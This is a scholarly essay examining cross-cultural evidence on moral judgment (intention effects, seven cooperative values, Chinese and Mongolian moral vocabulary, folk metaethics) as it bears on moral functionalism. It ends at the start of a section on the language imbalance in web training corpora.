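The ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together. This is modest evidence for a shared internal role clause, roughly that bad acts merit punishment, but it also makes the main result harder to interpret. An American who is lenient towards an accidental poisoner may think that the poisoner did nothing wrong, or that he did something wrong but is not to blame. Judgments of wrongness and blame can differ in principle, as judgments of acts and of people do. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants thought it right to kill one person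 to save others but thought badly of somebody who wanted to do it.

### Chiefs, chairmen and side effects

Moral judgments depend partly on intention, but they also affect whether people call an act intentional. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a plan because it will raise profits. The chairman knows that the plan will also affect the environment and says he doesn't care. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally, a difference known as the side-effect effect.

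Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, used a version of the chairman story about farming policy. In Samoa, Vanuatu and Costa Rica, a village high chief replaced the chairman. They found the usual tendency to call harm intentional more often than help in the United States, South Korea and one of two groups of workers on a Mexican coffee plantation, and weaker signs of it in Costa Rica, Honduras and the other plantation group. In Samoa the effect was reversed, with people more often saying that the chief had intentionally helped the environment than intentionally harmed it. Responses in Vanuatu leaned the same way.

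The reversal describes the average rather than most individuals. Participants in Samoa and Vanuatu heard both stories, and about half of the Samoans gave the same answer to each. Of the Samoans who changed their answer, 73% (about 37% of all the Samoans) called only the help intentional. Another 14% of all the Samoans showed the usual Western pattern. In Vanuatu, about 18 people showed the reversed pattern and 10 the usual one. Robbins and colleagues report this split as significant, but 28 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven nearly one time in five. The evidence for a reversal is therefore much stronger in Samoa.

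The reversal depends more on the chief's rank than on the word "chief". Americans who read about a high chief answered just as they did about a chairman. In a follow-up in the two Pacific societies, around 90% said that a chief intentionally helped the environment, but only 42% of Samoans and 56% of Ni-Vanuatu said so of a commoner. Participants also blamed the commoner more than the chief for doing harm. Robbins and colleagues suggest that blame in these villages implies punishment, which ordinary villagers have little authority to impose on a chief. The Costa Rican results fit this explanation less well, since the villagers there also have chiefs but showed no reversal, though only 21 of them took part.

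Rank mattered in the United States too, in a different way. About 92% of American students said that a chief executive harmed the environment intentionally, but roughly half said so of a co-worker. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if local authorities approved of it, or if it happened far away or long ago.

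Robbins and colleagues also report that calling an act intentional correlates with blame but not praise in the United States, and with praise but not blame in Samoa and Vanuatu. However, the correlation with praise is nearly the same in New York (0.34) and Samoa (0.33), although only the Samoan figure is statistically significant. The correlation with blame is higher in New York (0.66) than in Samoa (0.25). The evidence therefore supports a weaker link between intention and blame in Samoa, at least when the person to blame is a chief, but not a link between intention and praise that is specific to Samoa.

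### Direction and size

Knobe has since argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly robust, in that an effect found in one group usually appears in others. Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich, one of Barrett's co-authors, replied that differences between groups are common and that Knobe's account of the research is misleading. Reversals such as the Samoan one favour their view, but many other results could support either side, depending on whether one compares the direction of an effect or its size.

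In their experiment on intention, Barrett and colleagues estimated both the average effect of intent on moral judgment and how much that effect varies between societies. On the logarithmic scale of their statistical model, the average is 1.62 and the standard deviation between societies is 0.51. Intent therefore multiplies the odds of a harsher judgment by e^(1.62 − 0.51), or about 3.0, in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by e^(1.62 + 0.51), or about 8.4, in a society one standard deviation above it. At two standard deviations, the factors are 1.8 and 14. According to the model, intent makes judgments harsher in nearly every society, but the factor is almost eight times as large two standard deviations above the average as two below it.

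Barrett and colleagues reject the strong hypothesis that people everywhere consider reasons for action in most moral judgments, but accept the weak one that reasons play some role in every society. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* calls their conclusion common sense.

The direction of a difference in moral judgment may be enough for a psychologist who wants to know whether humans share a capacity, but the functionalist also needs its size. Two communities could both rate a deliberate poisoning at 1.8 on Barrett's scale, where 0 is neutral and 2 is very bad, while one rates an accidental poisoning at 0.2 and the other at 1.5. Both would judge the deliberate act worse, but the first would think the accidental poisoner had done almost nothing bad, and the second would think he had done something that deserves punishment.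 The clause they share is only comparative, like the ranking of the trolley cases that Awad and colleagues found.

### Seven rules in 60 societies

The ethnographic record gives a stronger impression of agreement. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used it to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory borrows game theory's idea of a non-zero-sum game, in which both sides can gain. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess. Bravery is included because rivals who can display their strength often settle a dispute without fighting.

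Curry and colleagues searched the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, for passages about morality in 60 societies that earlier researchers had selected to represent the world's regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material and had been studied by an ethnographer who knew the language and stayed for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704.

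Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement was moderate overall, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For dividing disputed goods, kappa was only 0.14, because the third reader had counted sharing of any kind. The three discussed their differences until they agreed. Of the 962 final observations, 961 presented the behaviour as morally good.

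The exception comes from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated. Seven other passages about Chuuk indicate that people there value respect for property. Curry and colleagues explain the exception as a case in which one form of cooperation, the display of dominance, outranks another. Their theory already allowed that people may condemn a cooperative act if it interferes with some larger cooperation, and may praise an uncooperative act that serves it. This qualification is reasonable, but it makes a genuine counterexample hard to find. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count as one.

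Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a word-counting program to extend the search to the whole archive. They compiled lists of English words for upholding and for violating each of the seven values, such as "alliance" and "renegade" for the group. The archive had 9,653 paragraphs indexed under ethics, covering 256 of its 331 societies, including the original 60. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method detected each value.

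| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Word lists, same 60 | Word lists, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

(For bravery, the word lists also cover generosity.)

The program agreed with the human readers on about 80% of paragraphs, but it could have agreed often without detecting any values. The readers found family values in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs that both had coded, so marking every paragraph "no" would have been right 94% of the time. The word lists picked out 579 paragraphs, of which the readers had marked only 110 (19%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 for the seven values. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the program overestimates how common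 the values are. They argue that it probably does so by about the same amount in the new societies, so the true figures there should resemble those for the original 60. They also found only small differences between world regions, but a measure this noisy could easily hide larger ones.

The program also doesn't distinguish praise from condemnation. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score, so extending the count to 256 societies doesn't extend the finding that the behaviours are always considered good. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages themselves, they found more apparent exceptions. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, some Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal, and the !Kung of southern Africa attached no value to fighting and admired healers instead. Alfano and colleagues think these cases show competition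 between the seven values rather than outright rejection of any of them. That is plausible for the Bedouin, whose victims were enemies.

### From "always good" to a shared theory

These studies support the functionalist claim that the seven rules belong to the common core more strongly for some rules than for others. The support for a rule depends on how many societies have any evidence on it. The figure of 961 out of 962 is less useful because it counts passages, and many passages describe the same society. Respect for property appears in 54 of the 60 societies, but the division of disputed goods appears in only nine. If a proportion p of all societies rejected a rule, the chance that n randomly chosen societies would include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a rough upper limit for p, which is about 5% with 54 societies and about 28% with nine. The record is therefore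 good evidence that hardly any society rejects respect for property altogether, but it would not be surprising if a quarter of societies rejected the rule about dividing goods.

Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to thin documentation. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values, but the correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between societies. They also report finding no case of explicit indifference to any of the seven, though ethnographers have little reason to record what people do not care about.

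The categories are very broad. Reciprocity covers both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands revenge for a killing and one that urges forgiveness both count as approving of it. Helping the group includes adopting local conventions, so almost any local rule that people take seriously could qualify. Curry and colleagues point out that societies with property rights differ over who may own what, including whether people may own each other. A slaveholder and an abolitionist might therefore both count as approving of respect for property, even though their input clauses conflict.

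Much of the agreement may also come from the ethnographers' vocabulary. Coders had to treat any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, but these phrases are already favourable in English. An ethnographer would probably write "nepotism" if people disapproved of a man for giving jobs to his cousins, and "recklessness" if they disapproved of him for taking risks. The count could therefore omit these cases of disapproval.

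Ethnographers may also disagree about the same people. One reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt and favour, while another reported that they consider help free and have no idea of a moral obligation to return it. The second ethnographer recalled a Navajo man who thanked him by saying "Thanks, you can do it again some day". Each account may be right about part of Navajo life. Coders can record the first as approval of reciprocity, but the coding scheme has no suitable category for the second, which describes the absence of an obligation rather than disapproval.

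The scheme also gives the same positive score to acts that people call good, virtuous or obligatory, so it can't distinguish a society where bravery is a duty from one where it is admirable but optional. The functionalist treats these two views of bravery as different clauses, since they attach different moral words to it.

Bloom also objects that the seven rules leave out much of morality, including sexual conduct, the treatment of the dead and the wrongness of hitting people. Curry and colleagues reply that people condemn harm when it is uncooperative and approve of it as punishment or self-defence. They also suggest that sexual morality may be about cooperation over mates. Another pair of critics mention the Indian prohibition on killing cows, and Curry and colleagues answer that people may regard the cow as a member of the family. These replies extend the theory to more of morality, but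 each also broadens the notion of cooperation. The philosopher David Wong warns in his comment that this notion may already be too indeterminate to settle which forms of cooperation suit which conditions.

A more serious gap for the functionalist is that the coders recorded whether a value was present but not how it ranked against the others. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that the duty of revenge only sometimes outweighed group harmony. Rankings can differ even within a single tradition. Wong cites Confucius, who held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, and the later Confucian Xunzi, who held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both approved of family loyalty and justice, so coders looking only for these values would record no difference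 between them.

### Why the two kinds of evidence seem to clash

Barrett and colleagues emphasise variation, while Alfano and colleagues describe their results as evidence for moral universalism, but the two groups studied different questions. The field experiments tested how people's judgment of a particular act changes with the circumstances, while the ethnographic studies examined which general kinds of conduct people approve of.

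The findings on theft show how the ethnographic records and the field experiments can both be right. Respect for property was the most widespread of the seven values in the hand-coded records. In the experiments, the effect of intention varied more between societies for the theft story than for any other, and several times as much as for the stories about hitting and poisoning. Communities can therefore all accept that stealing is wrong and still disagree about how to judge a man who takes the wrong bag by mistake. An ethnographer who asked about stealing in general would not find this disagreement.

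Collective responsibility also appears in both studies. Barrett and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why intention counts for less in some societies, since people who answer for a relative's wrongs are liable for things they never intended. The ethnographic codebook lists the same practice as an example of helping one's family, so a possible source of variation in one study is part of a universal value in the other.

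The two sets of results are compatible if the common core consists of general rules for typical cases, with local differences in scope, excuses and priorities. Whether such general rules could determine what "wrong" refers to is a separate question. The results would conflict only if we assumed that people who agree on the rules also agree on how to apply them. The archive could help to test that assumption, because ethnographers often describe feuds, compensation and trials. However, Curry and colleagues did not code whether people in those cases treated accidents as an excuse.

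## Experiments on moral words and on belief in one right answer

To Ramsify folk morality, someone first has to list the moral words that variables will replace. Most cross-cultural research starts from an English list and has translators find the counterparts. If a counterpart is used differently from the English word, the two languages do not supply the same variables, and clauses that look alike in translation may be about different things.

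### "Immoral" in English and Chinese

Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, asked about 600 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she...". The Chinese version used "mei daode", a variant of "bu daode", the usual dictionary translation of "immoral" and the term used in the later studies. Stealing was the most frequent example in Vancouver and Melbourne, while littering and spitting in the street were the most frequent in Shanghai. Killing was in the top ten in both Vancouver and Melbourne, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it.

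A student might leave killing off the list because it did not come to mind, so in a second study Buchtel and colleagues asked 480 students to call each of 26 acts "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table gives the percentage who chose "immoral".

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
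| Cheating on one's spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Ethnic prejudice | 65 | 54 | 55 |
| Disrespect towards parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Spitting on the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2 | 14 | 60 |

The 58% of Beijing students who did not call killing "bu daode" all said that it was wrong but that this was not the best word for it, so they were not more tolerant of murder than the Canadians. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that Confucian moral education explains the choice. In that tradition, morality means cultivating one's character, which shows in small daily acts, while murder is a matter for the criminal law. On that understanding, "bu daode" is too mild a word for a murderer, much as "inconsiderate" would be in English.

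So the two groups agree that killing is wrong but differ in the words they use to condemn it. Someone who searched a corpus for "immoral" and "bu daode" and treated them as equivalent would conclude that many Chinese people doubt that killing is wrong. It would be safer to search for the plainer Chinese words for "wrong" and "not good" that the researchers used in the second answer.

In a third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. Among Americans, the share who called an act immoral correlated more strongly with its harmfulness (0.92) than with its incivility (0.75). Among the Chinese, it correlated much more strongly with incivility (0.83) than with harmfulness (0.27). Yet the two groups largely agreed about which acts are harmful (a correlation of 0.80), and both rated killing close to the maximum.

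"Bu daode" seems to be a reasonable translation of "immoral". When Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate "immoral", 15 wrote "bu daode", and another 31 all preferred it to a word that also means "evil". Poor translation also does not easily explain why the Hong Kong participants in the main studies, who answered the same Chinese question as the Beijing students, gave answers that fell between Beijing's and the West's. The examples from Shanghai and Beijing also matched only moderately (a correlation of 0.46, against 0.89 for Vancouver and Melbourne). Even people who read and write Chinese do not seem to use "bu daode" in one settled way.

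### One English word, several Chinese ones

Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, accept these findings but conclude instead that "daode" does not mean "moral", even though bilinguals and dictionaries translate it that way. They reason that a word gets part of its meaning from the words it contrasts with. English speakers contrast the immoral with the merely ill-mannered. If "bu daode" means "immoral", Chinese speakers should contrast it in the same way with "bu wenming", which means uncultured or uncivilised.

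One study asked 349 people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list at least five acts. Some participants in each country listed immoral acts and others listed uncultured ones. In China, being loud, littering and spitting were the three most frequent answers for both "bu daode" (immoral) and "bu wenming" (uncultured). The ten most frequent immoral acts and the ten most frequent uncultured acts had seven in common in China, three in Lithuania and only one, stealing, in the United States.

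The contrast in English may depend on the choice of "uncultured", which made Americans think of swearing, farting, belching and picking one's nose. "Uncivilised" is at least as good a translation of "bu wenming", and it can apply to grave wrongs as well as bad manners. Buchtel's American participants rated acts using "uncivilised", and the acts they considered uncivilised were much more likely to be ones they called immoral. English speakers may therefore separate immorality from incivility less sharply than the lists suggest. The Chinese result is harder to explain by word choice, because spitting and littering headed the "bu daode" list regardless of the comparison.

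Dranseika and colleagues also looked for a Chinese term that better matched "immoral". They tried "bu lunli", from a word for ethics whose parts suggest patterned human relations, and "bu hefa", which means illegal. The "bu lunli" list featured unfilial conduct and adultery, and its top ten shared only stealing and adultery with the American list of immoral acts. The "bu hefa" list was closer to the American one, with killing, stealing, cheating and rape among the top five acts on both.

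English speakers thus use one word for an area that Chinese speakers divide among at least three. A functionalist could try to rebuild the English concept by calling an act immoral if it is "bu daode", "bu lunli" or "bu hefa". But that definition would include littering, as well as breaking traffic rules, which appeared among the ten most frequent illegal acts. A narrower definition would have to specify which illegal acts count as immoral, and Chinese speakers may have no use for that distinction.

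### A word made for the purpose

Mongolian had no word corresponding to "morality" before the Soviet period. According to *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (Berniūnas, 2019), people coined "yos surtakhuun" during that period to translate the European notion, which reached them through Russian. "Yos" covers rules, customs and etiquette, including how to enter a tent and hold a bowl, and "surtakhuun" means roughly "those things that have been taught". Newspapers and children's books now use the phrase.

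Berniūnas asked 95 Mongolians, most of them students, to list acts that are "yos surtakhuun" or the opposite. Respect came first on the positive list and disrespect on the negative one. The table shows the percentage of people who mentioned each act on the negative list and on the lists that Dranseika and colleagues collected.

| Act | American | Lithuanian | Chinese | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
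| Killing | 82 | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Stealing | 78 | 43 | 14 | 12 |
| Spitting | few or none | few or none | 42 | 12 |
| Littering | few or none | few or none | 47 | 8 |
| Disrespecting others | 5 | 16 | 4 | 33 |

The Mongolian figures come from 49 people, who answered the question at the end of a longer questionnaire and wrote only three items each on average. If they had written five, more of them might have listed killing. Lists of this kind measure which acts people think of first, which can be misleading. In Buchtel's second study, Chinese students almost never gave killing as an example, but 42% of those in Beijing called it "bu daode" when asked.

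The inventors of the Mongolian phrase "yos surtakhuun" meant it to have the meaning of a European word. Jackson and Pettit deny that such an intention guarantees that a word will have the intended meaning. In their example, someone hears that a boxer lost on a TKO and accepts this without knowing what a TKO is. The listener defers to people who know boxing but does not yet mean what they mean. Mongolians who learned the new phrase had even less reason to defer to Russians, since they already knew what "yos" meant and could manage with that meaning.

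### What "moralno dobro" would have to do

On Jackson and Pettit's account, English "morally good" and Croatian "moralno dobro", their own example, mean the same only if speakers of the two languages have mastered similar clauses of all three kinds. The shared Latin root of "morally" and "moralno" is irrelevant. Croatian speakers would have to apply "moralno dobro" to roughly the acts and people that English speakers call morally good. They would have to reason with it similarly, for instance by inferring that a morally good act is permissible but not that a polite act is morally good. They would also have to expect much the same of someone who sincerely used the phrase, such as some inclination to act accordingly.

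"Immoral" and "bu daode" meet the first two requirements poorly, since speakers apply them to different acts and connect them differently with incivility. Researchers have paid less attention to the third. Buchtel and colleagues cite research by Linda Skitka and others, who used the same translation of "moral" and found that moral conviction predicts support for ostracising people to a similar degree in China and the United States. The two words may therefore have similar effects on conduct even though people apply them to different acts. But Buchtel and colleagues doubt that Chinese people would shun a murderer less than someone who spits, which suggests that words other than "bu daode" can trigger the same response.

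Because the overlap is only partial, some disputes would be real and others merely verbal. A Canadian and a Beijing student who disagree about whether adultery is immoral could well have a real dispute. If they disagree about whether murder is immoral, they probably agree about murder itself and differ over what "immoral" means.

### Is morality a historical invention?

In a 2018 chapter that Berniūnas quotes, the philosopher Edouard Machery uses differences of this kind to argue that the division of norms into moral and non-moral ones did not evolve but is the product of "particular, still ill-understood, historical circumstances". Some languages have no words to mark this division. Machery reasons that every language would have them if the division were a basic feature of the human mind, just as every language has words for "ought", "good" and "bad".

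Machery relies here on the linguist Anna Wierzbicka. In *Moral sense*, Wierzbicka (2007) points out that the phrase "moral sense", which English-speaking psychologists use as if it named a part of human nature, has no equivalent in Spanish, German or Chinese, and that English had none either until the British moralists invented it. Accounts differ on how far her findings go. Berniūnas takes her to hold that many languages lack words even for "right" and "wrong", while Dranseika and colleagues group those two with the words that are found more widely than "morality". Machery's argument holds on either reading, but the difference matters for moral functionalists, because the terms they define are "right" and "wrong".

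An obvious weakness of the argument is that people can have a concept without having a word for it. The important question is whether they treat some norms differently from others. Machery and his colleagues began to test this with a questionnaire described in *Delineating the Moral Domain* (Machery, 2012). Participants read 20 statements, such as that many Americans think fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach, or that many members of the Kuna tribe in Panama think thieves should have their hands cut off. They say whether they agree, and then whether their own opinion is a moral judgment or another kind. In a passage from the 2018 chapter, quoted by Dranseika and colleagues, Machery reports that Americans distinguished sharply between moral and non-moral norms, while Indians did not seem to distinguish between them.

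But the second question uses the word "moral", so the answers may depend more on what that word means to participants than on how they think. Buchtel and colleagues mention that the nearest Hindi word for "morality" is close in meaning to "social norms". People who are asked whether a norm is a social norm will naturally say yes, whether it is about thieves or sunscreen.

### Hitting, whipping and eating the dog

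The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking children about acts such as hitting a classmate or leaving the classroom without permission. They asked how bad the act was, whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it, whether it would be all right at home or in another school, and why it was wrong. Children usually say that hitting is worse, and that it is wrong everywhere, even without a rule, because it is harmful or unfair. They say that leaving the room is wrong only where a rule forbids it. Turiel calls the first kind of norm moral and the second conventional. Children as young as two and a half draw this distinction, and researchers have found it in many countries.

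Machery argues that these answers stop falling into two groups when researchers ask about more than schoolroom misdeeds. If they always did fall into two groups, people everywhere would have a moral domain whatever their vocabulary. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told Brazilians and Americans about a family who cooked and ate their dog after a car had killed it. Poorer participants in both countries judged acts like this to be wrong everywhere, although nobody suffered harm or unfairness. In 2007 Daniel Kelly and his colleagues described an officer who gives a drunken sailor five lashes, either on a modern American ship or on a cargo ship 300 years ago. By contrast with Haidt's participants, people judged some harmful acts of this sort to be worse now than in the past, and less bad if the authorities allowed them.

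Paulo Sousa and his colleagues repeated Kelly's experiment and also asked participants to explain their answers. About 15 to 20% treated whipping, or the torture of terrorists, as wrong only in some places or only without authorisation. About half thought it fine to harm soldiers in training if someone had authorised it. Sousa pointed out that these participants often appealed to the victim's consent or to the good the act might do, and concluded that they had not mistaken a moral norm for a convention. Machery replies that, under Turiel's theory, people who think an act is wrong because it is harmful should think it wrong everywhere, even if it is useful, and that some of these participants did not.

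Sousa's defence is more convincing for the soldiers than for the terrorists. Authorisation may change what is being done to a recruit who has agreed to a brutal exercise, but a prisoner has not agreed to be tortured. Still, four out of five people answered the questions about whipping and torture as Turiel would expect. The experiments refute the claim that the features of a moral norm never separate, but those features still tend strongly to occur together, at least among the people tested.

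Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, ran the task in Mongolia. They told 266 students about acts that were harmful, unfair, disloyal, disrespectful to authority, impure or merely unconventional. Students who thought an act wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted disagreed, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. A student who said yes to both was treating the norm as moral in Turiel's sense. Students said yes to both for 85% of the judgments that a harmful act was wrong (69 of 81) and 66% of the judgments that a breach of convention was wrong (41 of 62).

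Students moralised harm and unfairness significantly more than convention, which gives some support to Turiel. But they did not moralise disloyalty, disrespect or impurity significantly more than convention, and as many as two thirds thought bad manners would be wrong even in a country where everybody has them. The distinction between morality and convention is weaker still in China. *Moralization East and West* compared Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants, using cases without the disputed words, and found that the Chinese moralised conventional offences more often than the Americans did. *Beyond the Moral Domain* (Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika, 2019) also found that Chinese participants had firm convictions about norms of cultured behaviour. How uncivilised an act seemed was the best predictor of conviction, though harm and unfairness predicted it as well.

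So people in all these countries treat some norms, including norms against harm, as independent of anyone's authority, but they differ in how many other norms they treat this way. This makes a modest form of Machery's claim about the moral domain plausible. The habit of separating harm and fairness from manners and calling only the former "moral" seems to be local to some cultures, even if the reaction to harm is not.

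Moral functionalism's definitions depend on where the boundary between moral and other words is drawn. Suppose that Chinese folk morality includes the clause "acts that are bu wenming are bu daode". If "bu wenming" is a moral word, a variable replaces it, and the clause means only that acts with one unknown property also have another. If it is a word for manners, it keeps its ordinary meaning and ties "bu daode" directly to spitting and shouting, which constrains much more tightly what "bu daode" can refer to. Jackson and Pettit write their theory with n moral words, but they do not say how to count them in a language whose speakers draw the boundary elsewhere or not at all.

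### Must one of them be wrong?

Frank Jackson claims that ordinary people expect moral views to converge. Psychologists have tested a related belief, that moral questions have one right answer. In the usual design, a participant gives an opinion on a moral question, learns that another person holds the opposite view, and then says whether one of them must be mistaken. Researchers count "yes" as belief in objectivity and "no, both could be right" as a form of relativism.

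Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, used this method with American students. On average, the students treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and as far more objective than statements about convention or taste. But their answers varied widely between moral questions. They were much more likely to think there is one right answer about robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday than about abortion or assisted suicide. They were most willing to accept that nobody is mistaken when the question was one that people argue about, which fits poorly with Jackson's suggestion that people argue because they expect to reach agreement.

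In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues varied who disagreed with a moral judgment. Participants read about a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive, or one who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. A fellow student condemns the act, but someone else sees nothing wrong with it. This second person is another student, a member of an isolated warrior tribe, or an extraterrestrial whose people care nothing for love or friendship and want to fill the universe with equilateral pentagons. When both were students, participants tended to agree that one of them must be wrong. They were less sure when the second person was the warrior, and tended to reject the claim when it was the extraterrestrial. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern as students in the United States.

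James Beebe and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, found that people in China, Poland and Ecuador attributed objectivity to moral statements in very similar patterns. People were more likely to consider a statement objective when they held a strong opinion about it and when they thought their society agreed. Thomas Pölzler, Tomabechi and Suzuki (2022) also found broad similarity across cultures, but they reported that laypeople tend to deny that morality is objective, though the extent varies somewhat between places.

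If that is right, people in different countries may share a view about moral truth, but it may not be the one Jackson attributes to them. The evidence is indirect, however, because believing in one right answer is different from expecting everyone to agree. A person can believe there is one right answer and expect wicked people never to accept it, or can expect the whole world to agree eventually, as it may about what to wear, without thinking anyone was mistaken. To test Jackson's claim directly, researchers would have to ask people what they think would happen after a long, honest and well-informed discussion.

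### What participants think the question is

David Moss and Lance Bush (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants do not understand these questions as the researchers intend. Participants may take "Neither of them need be mistaken" to mean that nobody can tell who is right, that both have good reasons for their opinions, or that one should not be rude about other people's views. They may also imagine different facts, such as that the warrior's tribe has too little food to raise every child. Participants who answer for any of these reasons have not denied that there is one right answer about the act as described.

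Beebe's finding about social agreement fits this suspicion. A person who sees intelligent people on both sides of the abortion debate has good reason to doubt her own opinion but no particular reason to doubt that a correct one exists. If she expresses doubt about her own opinion by choosing the answer meant for people who doubt that any opinion is correct, researchers will record her as a relativist about abortion and an objectivist about bank robbery.

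Moral functionalism predicts a different problem with the extraterrestrial. A creature that cares only about pentagons shares almost none of our input clauses. On Jackson and Pettit's account, its word for "wrong" would not mean what ours means, so it and the student might both be saying something true. A participant who sensed this would say that neither need be mistaken, but could still believe that murder is objectively wrong. A relativist and an objectivist who doubts the translation could therefore give the same answer.

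*Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, 2020) reports a study designed to address such worries about validity. Most participants still denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends both on a person's own beliefs and on the dominant beliefs of that person's culture. So confusion does not explain all the apparent relativism. But with careful instruction, people who had no opinion about moral truth may form one while the researcher explains the options. It would then be doubtful whether that opinion was part of folk morality before the study.

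### Could "wrong" refer to nothing?

The philosopher Don Loeb (2008), in *Moral Incoherentism*, considers what would follow if ordinary people were committed both to the objectivity of morality and to its denial. In functionalist terms, folk morality would contain two clauses:

1. If two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken.
2. Two people can disagree about whether an act is wrong without either of them being mistaken.

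No property can satisfy both clauses. If both are essential to how people use "wrong", the word refers to nothing, just as "round square" does. Loeb presents this incoherence as a hypothesis for researchers to test empirically. If it is true, it threatens moral functionalism even without cultural differences, because a single village whose inhabitants held both clauses would have a theory with no realizer.

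Michael Gill, who replied to Loeb in the same volume, agrees that ordinary moral talk contains elements of both kinds but doubts that they occur in the same contexts. People may presuppose a single right answer when they talk about murder but not when they talk about some other question. Clause 1 would then apply only in some contexts and clause 2 only in others, so they would not contradict each other. Goodwin and Darley's results are what one would expect on this view, if their participants understood the question. The difficulty for a functionalist is that "wrong" may have different roles in different conversations, so that even one speaker's use of the word would need more than one definition.

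The usual functionalist reply is simpler: remove the inconsistency from the folk theory. Robinson thinks this will often be more sensible than concluding that people are talking about nothing. Dropping clause 1 or clause 2 also seems to lose little, because neither specifies which acts are wrong, and a set of properties that fitted the rest of the theory would still fit it just as well.

Robinson adds the condition that people must still be committed in some sense to the theory that remains. Loeb can use this condition to support his argument. When people learned that nobody could cast spells, they concluded that there were no witches, rather than revising the theory of witches to fit some harmless old women. But when they learned that atoms could be split, they kept believing in atoms. Which case wrongness resembles depends on what people would say if they gave up objectivity. Participants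 who deny objectivity in experiments evidently still call things wrong, so for them at least, the use of the word does not depend on clause 1 being true.

Which clause people give up also matters. If they keep clause 1 and convergence fails, two communities whose words refer to different properties can both speak truly, even though under clause 1 one of them must be mistaken. If they keep clause 2, a failure to converge contradicts nothing they believe, and Jackson's fallback, that acts are right or wrong for a given moral community, becomes quite close to common sense.

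The responses of Sarkissian's participants suggest a compromise in which clause 1 holds only between people who share a way of life. This restricted clause is consistent with clause 2, and the fallback would make it true if everyone who shared a way of life belonged to one moral community. But Jackson assigns people to communities by where reflection would lead them, so two brothers in Glasgow who share a way of life can belong to different communities. When they disagree, both will probably still think that one of them must be wrong.

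## What language models show about the morality in a global text corpus

A global text corpus is too large for anyone to read in full, so researchers usually study the morality it contains by questioning a language model trained on it. The model's answers depend on the text, but also on which pages its developers collected and how they modified the model after training it on them.

### What a web corpus contains

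Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always been biased towards English, and invited speakers of other languages to suggest websites. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives only a rough idea of the imbalance because it counts websites rather than pages in the crawl. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, almost the same as a year earlier.

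Some languages with many speakers are nearly absent from Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, uses statistics from a 2026 crawl and lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati is the native language of about 65.5 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, but accounts for only 0.0127% of the pages, so its share of people is about 63 times its share of pages. For Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers and 0.0046% of pages, the ratio is about 90. The 1.7 billion total is rough because the report traced a source for the number of speakers in only seven cases.

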